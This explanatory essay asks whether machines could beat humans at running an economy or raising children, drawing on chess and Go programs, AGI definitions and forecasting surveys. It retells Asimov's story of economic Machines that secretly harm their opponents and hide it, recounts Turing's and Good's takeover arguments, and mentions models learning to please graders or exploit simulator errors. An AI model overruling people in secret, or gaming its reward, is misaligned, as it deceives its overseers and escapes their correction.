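# Machines that outperform humans at general tasks, such as running an economy or raising children

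## The claim and where it comes from

Computers have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016. A much broader claim is that future machines could also outperform humans at general tasks, such as running an economy or raising a child. These tasks are open-ended, with many different parts, no fixed rules and no agreed score. People who make this claim often use "robot" to mean any machine that acts on the world by itself, with or without a body. The word then covers both a program that trades on a company's account and an embodied robot, such as a machine with arms that bathes a baby.

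The claim runs together three statements:

1. Machines could do every part of such a task.
2. Machines could do the task better than humans do it.
3. Humans could put machines in charge of the task.

Each of the three statements can be true while another is false. Suppose a machine teaches reading, plans meals and notices a fever, but cannot lift a two-year-old out of the bath. It does not do every part of raising a child, however well it does the rest. Another machine might do every part and do it badly. Chess programs play better than any grandmaster, and nobody has had to give them authority over anything. Machines could also end up in charge before they are better than people, because people might hand over a job to a machine that is cheaper or that a competitor already uses. The "could" in the last statement concerns what may happen, so someone can accept all three statements and still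 think that humans ought to keep the job.

### Two narrow systems

The machines that won at chess and Go were narrow systems, each good at one bounded task. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes narrow AI as AI that developers train for a particular task or small set of tasks and must retrain for anything new.

Deep Blue, a chess computer from IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. The project had begun at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985, and its engineers prioritized speed from the start, building a dedicated chip to generate legal chess moves. A forerunner called Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Deep Blue searched well over a hundred times as many positions a second and scored them with a formula its makers had written by hand. The chips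 generated only chess moves and the formula weighed only features of chess positions, so Deep Blue could not have played even a simpler game such as draughts.

This approach did not work for Go because the game is so much larger. A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 80 moves; for Go the figures are about 250 and 150. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a program that learned from records of expert games and then from self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, a result that experts had thought at least a decade away. In that match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had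 against Kasparov. In a more famous match in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. By then, according to Naked Capitalism's *What Is Artificial Intelligence* (2017), machines had also overtaken the best humans at Scrabble, Othello and the quiz show Jeopardy!.

O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* says that AlphaGo's software could not have mastered chess, though the same general approach probably could. That guess was right. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord recounts how AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, learned both chess and Go from scratch with a single algorithm. This extended the approach to several board games, but they all had fixed rules and a winner. Silver and colleagues had hoped for more. They ended their paper by suggesting that human-level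 performance might now be within reach in other domains that had seemed intractable. Anyone who argues from success at Go to machines running an economy is relying on some version of that hope.

### From Butler to Nature

People worried about machines taking charge before computers existed. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, relates that the English writer Samuel Butler spent four years in New Zealand and got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In June 1863 he sent a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, under the name Cellarius. It argues that usefulness to humans determines which mach. designs survive, as natural selection does for animals. Clocks, for example, might be replaced by watches and die out as the great prehistoric reptiles did. Butler expected this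 process to produce humanity's successors. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live comfortably, since machines would still need people to build and repair them.

The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Butler replies that the objection proves human servitude has already begun. It is hard to say how far he was joking, but his reply contains a serious test of control. People pass it if they could still do without the machines. A society that cannot switch off its steam engines fails, even though a steam engine has no intellect. Butler's case for machine supremacy therefore depends very little on machines being better than people at what people do.

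Alan Turing, a mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, questioned the common view that a machine cannot think for people. He did so in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk to The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, he said, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler later developed his ideas about machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, lists the talk under the idea that machine takeover might quickly follow machine intelligence.

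In that passage, Turing uses "therefore" to go from superior thinking to control without describing whether machines would seize control, be given it or gain it through our neglect. He knew that superior thinking might not lead to control. In another warning from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing considered machines that think better than we do but that we still keep in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought that our species would still feel "greatly humbled".

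The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could surpass people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as one that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people can, its products would do better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes this passage with Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

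The most important word in the definition is "all". Deep Blue surpassed Kasparov at one intellectual activity, chess, but could not design a better Deep Blue, so it did not set off an intelligence explosion. The definition also covers only intellectual activities, so a machine could meet it and still be unable to change a nappy. Good was fairly modest about the economy. In a line that Roanoke College includes among quotations about his work, such machines make "useful political and economic suggestions", which leaves the decisions to someone else.

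In April 2016, *Nature*'s editors defended a loose group of people worried about AI, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, as Symons describes in *Artificial concerns?*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, had given the group a mocking "Luddite award". The editorial, excerpted in Ethical Psychology's *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016), contains a short version of Good's argument, in which machines and robots that "outperform humans across the board" could improve themselves beyond human control, and their interests might not match ours. The editors called this an extreme scenario that nobody could discount, but they objected to treating it as the only concern. They also discussed mass surveillance and the loss of repetitive but skilled jobs.

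Ord argues in Nautilus that humans control their own future because of their mental abilities. Writers on catastrophic risk care about the claim because machines that surpassed those abilities in almost every domain might end that control. Aguirre adds that machines could gain control without seizing it, since people could hand it over step by step as they let faster and cheaper machines replace them in work and decisions.

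### A nursemaid and four Machines

Good remarked that people outside science fiction seldom made his point, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. By then, the American writer Isaac Asimov had published one story about machines raising children and another about machines running an economy. These became the first and last stories in his collection *I, Robot* (1950).

In "Robbie", first published in 1940, a mute robot works as nursemaid to a girl called Gloria Weston. Her mother objects that the robot might malfunction and hurt Gloria, and that a child who prefers a robot to other children might never learn to get on with people. Her father answers that a robot deserves more trust than a human nursemaid because its makers built it for this one purpose: "He just can't help being faithful and loving and kind." The parents send Robbie back to the factory and buy a collie,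 but Gloria pines for him. Her father then arranges a factory tour so that she will see robots as mere objects. During the tour, she runs in front of a moving vehicle to reach Robbie. He saves her, and her mother gives in.

Asimov assumed that the hard engineering was solved. Robbie can do what a nursemaid does and has exactly the character his makers wanted. The story raises the question of whether a childhood spent with a perfectly reliable machine is good for the child, but does not really answer it. Robbie's rescue of Gloria refutes Mrs. Weston's fear that he is dangerous, but has no bearing on her fear about Gloria's dealings with other people. If anything, Gloria's misery without Robbie gives that second fear some support.

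Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four computers, the Machines, each manage the economy of one region of the Earth. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors in their output and finds that the errors have hurt people and companies with ties to a movement against the Machines. He suspects that the movement is disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. Susan Calvin, a robot expert, tells him that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Machines have extended this law from individuals to humanity. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they do a little harm to a few opponents and keep quiet about it to avoid anger and resistance.

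Here Asimov assumed that the Machines manage resources better than any human could, and that "the good of humanity" is something definite that they can work out. He left open whether people lose anything when a machine that governs them well also overrules them in secret. Byerley is horrified at first, but Calvin answers that humanity never fully controlled its future, because economic forces and the need to survive always determined its choices. There is also a more practical difficulty, which is that Byerley, the highest official in the world, could not tell a mistake by the Machines from a deliberate policy.

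No machine in either story turns on its makers, so the stories focus on who is in charge. The Westons can and do send Robbie back, but nobody can send back the Machines. The two jobs also require different things of a machine, since a computer can direct an economy without moving, while a nursemaid needs a body and a relationship with one particular child.

### Why these tasks test the claim

Both tasks lack the features that made Go manageable. A game of Go ends after a few hours with a result that both players accept. A childhood lasts about eighteen years, an economy never stops, and the effects of a decision in either may take decades to show. Go games can also be played in large numbers. Silver and colleagues trained the part of AlphaGo that judges positions on 30 million positions, each from a different game, but nobody can repeat a childhood even once to see the effect of changing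 one thing.

The lack of a score is probably the deeper difficulty. Aguirre observes that AI systems can usually learn to reach a goal if people can clearly define the goal or a measure of success. People cannot do this for an economy, because more output, less inequality and a cooler climate conflict with one another, and two economists who agree on every fact may still rank them differently. Parents disagree in the same way about obedience and independence. Ord, in Nautilus, considers human values too complex and subtle for anyone to write down by hand, and adds that people hold different values and change them. The claim that machines could do these tasks better therefore means little until somebody has chosen an objective, which is whatever the system is to maximise, including the weight it gives to different people and goods.

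Whoever makes that choice makes it for other people. A Go player chooses to play and knows what counts as winning. But children have no say in how adults raise them, and an economy's aims bind people who voted against those aims or are not yet born.

Running an economy and raising children shape nearly everything else. An economy determines who has work and food, and who can afford a newspaper or an army. Upbringing forms the adults who will later decide, among other things, how much to leave to machines. If a machine raised a generation badly, the harm would go beyond that of a program losing a game of Go, because the machine would also have formed the people who were supposed to notice.

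## What "more capable than humans at general tasks" means

Once people have chosen an objective for running an economy or raising a child, they still have to decide how well a machine must achieve it to count as better than humans. Most attempts to set this threshold are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. These definitions differ so much that some AI researchers think AGI already exists, while respondents to one recent survey gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by around 2100.

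A precise version of the claim has to specify which humans the machine must outperform, which tasks count, how much the work may cost, how often the machine may make mistakes, and how much people may help it.

### The choices

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares how three AI companies define artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft describes it as the point where an AI can "match human performance at all tasks". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In each case, "humans" could mean the best person at the task, a random person or an average one. Some discussions compare AI with humanity as a whole.

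Aguirre doubts that there is a "human level". People differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, and a machine may be far above people at some things while still below them at others. He therefore sorts systems into grades. A human-competitive system performs like an average person, and an expert-competitive one reaches expert level on most tasks. Full AGI does roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level, which no single human can do. He reserves "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms the combined expertise of many humans.

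The average person is a sensible comparison for raising children, because ordinary adults do it. An economy's results come from households, companies, banks, courts and ministries responding partly to one another's decisions, so no individual, however brilliant, is a sensible comparison for running one. A machine could therefore be better than every economist at economics without being better than humans at running an economy.

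Requiring a machine to do "all" tasks rather than "most" can add decades to a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and counted only the tasks that humans do for pay. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of those tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. The last few tasks may also matter most. For example, a machine that could do 90% of a parent's tasks still couldn't raise a child if it couldn't tell a tantrum from a seizure.

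Cost matters because a machine that does a job better at twenty times the price will replace few people. Reliability gets less attention in the definitions, though it may matter more. Aguirre points out that if each step of a 20-step job is 97% reliable, the whole job comes out right only about half the time. Child care has far more steps. Suppose a carer makes 50 decisions a day that affect a child's safety. Over eighteen years that is about 330,000 decisions, so a carer who errs once in 100,000 would still make about three dangerous mistakes, too few to noticeably change an average score.

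The same work can lead to different judgements of a machine's ability, depending on how much human help is allowed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a six-level scale for the automation of AI research and development, from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that over 90% of this work is at level 3, "AI collaborates", or higher. But according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems did only 26% of Anthropic's R&D work in August 2026 with no more than high-level human supervision. Someone could therefore say that AI does nearly all of the work or about a quarter of it. OpenAI's research organisation instead counts 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday, but this doesn't show how much of that effort was useful.

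Requiring a machine to work alone can also hold it to a higher standard than humans, because parents consult doctors and grandmothers and send their children to school.

### The main definitions, applied to both cases

The definition in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", depends on what "economically valuable" covers. If it covers only paid work, the definition includes a nanny's work but not a mother's, even when both do the same things for the same child. A broader reading would include both, since a family that stops doing the work has to pay someone else to do it. Even then, a system could outperform humans at "most" of this work and still fail at child care altogether. The definition also covers jobs within an economy, such as accounting or buying steel, but not directing the economy as a whole. Machines could outperform people in most of those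 jobs while prices, laws and voters still determined the economy's direction.

Fletcher and Khan describe two other economic tests, which fit running an economy or raising children even less well. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes if an employer hires it after it has done the job, without learning that it is an AI. "Transformative AI" has arrived once AI passes for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Under this weighting, badly paid child care counts for little and unpaid parenting doesn't count at all, and no employer hires anyone to run an economy. The other test ties AGI to $100 billion in profits, as Microsoft and OpenAI did according to leaked documents. The two companies can write that figure into a contract, but a firm could earn that much from software that nobody would trust with a child or a central bank.

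AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two stricter definitions, given in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" is the point where "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore aspects of the work for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror.

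"Every task" covers work in the home more clearly than OpenAI's wording does, although "human workers" leaves some doubt about parents. The occupations version covers nursery staff but probably not parents, since parenthood is not an occupation. The exception for human advantages is a bigger problem. If part of what a child gets from a parent depends on the parent being human, both definitions exclude that part, and machines could satisfy them even if children did worse in the machines' care. A similar problem arises with running an economy. A finance minister has the authority to tax people because they, or their representatives, granted it, so a machine could draw up a better budget and still lack the authority to impose it.

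The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is more precise about the human benchmark and the cost. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. A footnote on the same page sets a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

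A system could meet either version of the definition without being able to hold a baby. The definition suits running an economy better than raising children, because most senior jobs in a treasury or a central bank are desk jobs. But a treasury with excellent officials can still run the economy badly, for instance if its departments pursue conflicting aims. A system that outperforms nine in ten officials at their own work therefore might not outperform the treasury as a whole.

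The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher bar in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. This covers the thinking involved in running an economy or raising children, but not physical work such as lifting and washing. The definition also doesn't specify whether the machine has to exceed individuals or groups. Aguirre's version is more useful for an economy because it compares the machine to collective expertise.

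*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal, with 33 authors, that measures abilities instead of work. The proposal borrows a psychological theory that divides human mental ability into broad domains, and it defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" across all ten of them. The tested systems were strong on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. That weakness would matter in a carer who has to remember what frightened a child last month. A well-educated adult is roughly the right mental standard for a parent, though meeting it doesn't guarantee good parenting. It is the wrong standard for running an economy, because no well-educated adult could do that alone.

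Aguilera Briones also scores the definitions on whether they could settle a public argument about the arrival of AGI. There are five criteria, each with a grade of high, partial or low:

- Would competent people agree on the result of a test?
- Does the definition demand breadth?
- Does it make clear whether the system must act on its own?
- Does it specify the comparison?
- Does its meaning stay stable over time?

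A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict and who certifies that verdict. No definition is rated high on all five criteria. OpenAI's charter is rated "partial" on all five. The 2025 proposal is rated high on three, as is the researcher François Chollet's approach, which measures how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for. The popular idea that AGI is whatever outperforms people at many tasks is rated low on four.

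The paper then tests the claim that the AI systems of 2023–2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim could be confirmed only under the popular idea of AGI. Under the economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI had replaced workers on a large scale, and under the ability-based definitions it was not confirmed. One person chose the definitions, graded them and ran the test, so the grades are an informed opinion. The results do not apply to later systems. People still make such claims. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman hinted in September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era.

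The grades do not measure how well a definition fits the two test cases. Tests of individual ability get the best grades, but a high score on them is weak evidence that a machine could run an economy or care for a child. The economic definitions are closer to both jobs because they concern actual work, but they are much harder to apply.

### How wording moves the forecasts

AI Impacts' surveys give the clearest evidence of how much wording matters. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116. The same gap appears in each round of the survey:

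| Survey year | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a wait of 122 years.

This gap is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every, or nearly every, occupation too. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether the researchers really expect people to have machines that do everything better, including AI research, and then leave them unused for generations.

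Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question went to a different and smaller group, who first had to estimate when machines could do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs, which is roughly the respondents' own field. The word "occupation" may have led some to consider physical work they would otherwise have overlooked, or some may have estimated when people would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

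If thinking about a concrete job does lead researchers to predict a later date, it could affect their predictions about running an economy and raising children. They might well give "raising a child" a later date than any single task within it, such as planning a week of meals or explaining fractions, because the phrase brings to mind the whole job, with all its awkward parts. None of the surveys covered here asked them about this.

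The form of the question affects the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Half of the 2023 respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and for the tasks version their answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for particular years, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single date. When the tasks and occupations questions are pooled, the range runs from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This seems to represent the researchers' beliefs more fairly than 2047 or 2116 alone.

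The newest survey round came out in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis included 1,580 researchers and that about 10% of those invited responded. The survey again defined high-level machine intelligence as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. The dates of 2042 and 2098 therefore leave out much of what the best-informed people know, and everything that happened in 2025 and 2026.

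In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at forecasting. It asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI in the institute's sense exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, so someone who held exactly the experts' median views would reach even odds of AGI some years after 2050.

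Differences in wording don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher price than AI Impacts' does, so its AGI should arrive earlier, but the experts' date is eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042. The two groups consist of different people, and a panel's vote may lag behind the event. The experts may also be too cautious. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours. The best AI could handle 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate when the survey opened, and a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

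Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses lists of tests instead of comparing machines with workers. The list for its question on "weakly general AI" includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The list for its harder question, on the "first general AI system", includes passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a complicated model car. A machine might pass every test on both lists and still be no use in raising children or running an economy. Forecasters expect the harder question's requirements to be met later. In March 2025 Aguirre cited the site for a 25% chance of AGI, by one definition or another, within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five.

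Under a looser definition, some researchers think such machines already exist. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9% thought there was already a superintelligence, defined as a system considerably better than the best human experts in many fields. The sample is small, but the change in definition alone seems to have moved about a sixth of the respondents from yes to no.

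People also give very different answers to the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked people how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of the staff at Anthropic, which published the survey, said at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff know more about AI than most people and may have more faith in their own products. The two groups also have different jobs, so they were not really forecasting the same thing.

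### A working definition

None of these forecasts estimates when machines could run an economy or raise a child better than humans do, because none of the definitions covers either job. One definition that fits both compares machines with the best human arrangement now in use. Under this definition, machines are more capable than humans at a general task when the people affected judge their results to be at least as good and the machines cost no more. From here on, "better than humans" has this meaning. Equal results are enough because neither quality nor price is then a reason to keep people in the job, though there may be other reasons.

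The definition uses the word "arrangement" because there is no single person to compare the machine with. For a child, it means parents together with the relatives, friends, teachers and doctors they rely on. For an economy, it means the markets, companies, courts, central bank and elected government of a country that manages these things well. The arrangement must be "now in use", so the machine is not compared with perfect parents or textbook economies. It must also be the "best" one, so outperforming a neglectful home or a collapsing state is not enough, though a machine that could do only that might still matter enormously to a neglected child.

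People already use machines for these tasks, from baby monitors to trading software. The test therefore compares today's results with the results when machines also do the parts that people now do. If a teacher gets better results with an AI tutor than alone, teaching by humans has improved, but this doesn't show that a machine would do better without the teacher. The comparison also has to cover a whole childhood, or many years of an economy, so that it counts rare disasters as well as average results.

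"Judged by the people affected" is the weakest part of the definition. A baby cannot judge at all, and an adult raised by a machine will judge with values that the machine helped to form. In an economy, the people affected will disagree, and the definition has no rule for weighing a majority's gains against a minority's losses. But the alternatives look worse. Developers would be judging their own machines, and outside experts would impose their own view of a good childhood or a fair economy on people who may not share it.

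A parent's time is also hard to price. If it counts as free because nobody pays for it, hardly any machine will be cheap enough to compete. Valuing it at a nanny's wage makes a human upbringing very expensive, and so much easier for a machine to undercut. Many parents would object to both figures because they want to spend at least some of that time with their children.

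## Whether success at chess and Go carries over to open-ended tasks

No machine has raised a child or run a national economy, so nobody can yet compare the results with those of the best human arrangement. People who expect machines to do better than humans at such tasks argue instead from what machines have already done, and games are their clearest cases. In Nautilus, Ord calls the ability to learn games perhaps the most important sign of things to come. The argument has three premises:

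1. Machines surpass the best humans at any task that they can practise on a large scale against a clear score.
2. Machines can practise general tasks in this way, or can learn them from human records and apply what they learned to new cases.
3. No human ability is beyond a physical machine.

The conclusion is that machines can surpass humans at general tasks.

This argument has a gap. In premise 1, machines become superhuman through practice, but in premise 2 a machine can also learn from human records, and such a machine might only become as good as the people who left them. Premise 3 is that a suitable machine is possible, which doesn't show how to build one. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how many tasks machines can practise, and on how good they can become without practice.

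### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is strong evidence for premise 1 because it started with only the rules of each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. A neural network takes in a board position. It produces a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's settings are random at the start, so its first outputs are useless.
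2. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. It follows 800 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that it has not tried often. The search then gives each move a new probability, π, based on how many lines went through it.
3. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves according to π. At the end, the rules give the result, *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
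4. An update changes the network's settings, θ, to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to π. The next games use the updated network.

The update tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

If the network forecasts 0.2 for a player who then loses, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, whereas a forecast of −0.9 would have given 0.01. The term with the logarithm shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those from the search. The term with *c* penalises large settings, which helps stop the network from memorising particular games.

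The cycle works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network suggested. The update trains the network to suggest those moves straight away, so the next search has a better starting point. DeepMind (2017) says each round slightly improves AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go.

The developers trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. Chess took 9 hours and 44 million games, shogi (Japanese chess) took 12 hours and 24 million, and Go took 34 hours and 21 million. The chess copy then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to promising moves. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. "General"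 here means that one method worked for three board games, although the copy trained on chess could not play Go.

The method relied on three things that board games provide:

- An exact simulator. The program knew the rules perfectly, so it could work out the position that any sequence of moves would lead to.
- An unambiguous result. Even Go needed some help with this, because the scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. The developers of AlphaGo Zero trained it with a different set of rules that a computer can apply to any final position.
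- Millions of cheap repeats. In training, a chess move took 40 milliseconds, and 5,000 specialised chips generated the games.

Ord describes a 2015 algorithm that learned dozens of very different Atari games from only the score and the raw pixels. But it still had a score, and its makers could restart the games as often as they liked. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues note that methods very similar to those first developed for games have worked well in robotics and industrial control. They describe their own approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything. Running an economy and raising children don't fit that description, because both sides of a trade can gain and a parent cannot see what a child is thinking.

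### The same amount of practice for children and economies

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It played them in about 196 rounds of 25,000, each using the best version of the program so far. Training a machine to raise children this way would take about 3,500 years, because each round would last an 18-year childhood. Finding enough children would be less of an obstacle, since many countries have more than 4.9 million. AlphaGo Zero also began by playing at random, so a machine trained the same way would act at random while caring for the first 25,000 children.

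Economies would take even longer. If a policy's main effects took five years to appear and all of the world's roughly 200 national economies took part, each would need about 24,500 policy cycles, or more than 120,000 years. Unlike the rules of Go, an economy would change so much in that time that the early lessons would be worthless. The trials would also interfere with one another, because a crisis in one country spreads to its trading partners.

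A good simulator would let a system practise without waiting for real outcomes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect future systems to find good policies for situations nobody has faced before by simulating the results of different choices. AlphaZero had an exact simulator of its games, but nobody has one of a toddler or of a country's reaction to a new tax. A system that practises in an inexact simulator may learn to exploit its errors. For example, if the simulated toddler never puts small objects in its mouth, the system has no reason to learn to pick them up off the floor.

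AlphaGo Zero also learned from far more games than a person could play. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, less than 4% of the program's total. Parents often raise a first child well without having raised one before, and a finance minister may see only one or two serious crises in a career. People learn such tasks from few examples of their own, but they also draw on other people's examples through their own childhood, their relatives' advice and what they read. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues similarly note that human knowledge of Go comes from millions of games played over thousands of years, condensed into patterns, proverbs and books.

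Premise 2 does not require thousands of years of experiments, because machines can use those records too. But they would have to learn as much from the records as people do, and leading researchers doubt that they can yet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed learning from a few examples and learning continuously among the gaps in current systems (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on Google's Gemini models, says that reasoning in today's models keeps getting more general, but that they still cannot learn from experience (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*).

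### What language models add

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of human writing. This text includes parenting manuals, complaints from sleepless parents and the minutes of central banks, so a model learns something about nearly every part of raising children and running an economy without practising either.

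Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn, however, that data from human experts may impose a ceiling on the performance of a system that learns from it. In a test that supports this, they trained one network to predict the moves of human experts and compared it with AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play. The first network became better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The ceiling may be less of a problem for general tasks. A machine that matched a good paediatrician, a good teacher and a patient grandmother would know more than most parents, and equal results at no greater cost would be enough to count as better than humans.

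The next stage of training, reinforcement learning, brings back practice. The system tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A model can practise this way on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly, cheaply and without dispute. For example, a program can compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against tests. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with showing that this training improves reasoning.

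This gives language models some of AlphaZero's advantages, but only for certain tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the standard method fails for "the vast majority of real-world tasks", because no program can check whether the result is right. Developers therefore hope that skills from mathematics and code will carry over to other work, or that they can invent a way to score that work.

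### Scores for tasks that have none

One way to invent a score is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. *Beyond Score Prediction* calls such judgements highly subjective and warns that models may learn to produce answers the judge likes instead of doing the task well. Another way is to use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second AI model, the grader, checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 2 and misses one with a weight of 3 gets a reward of 0.7.

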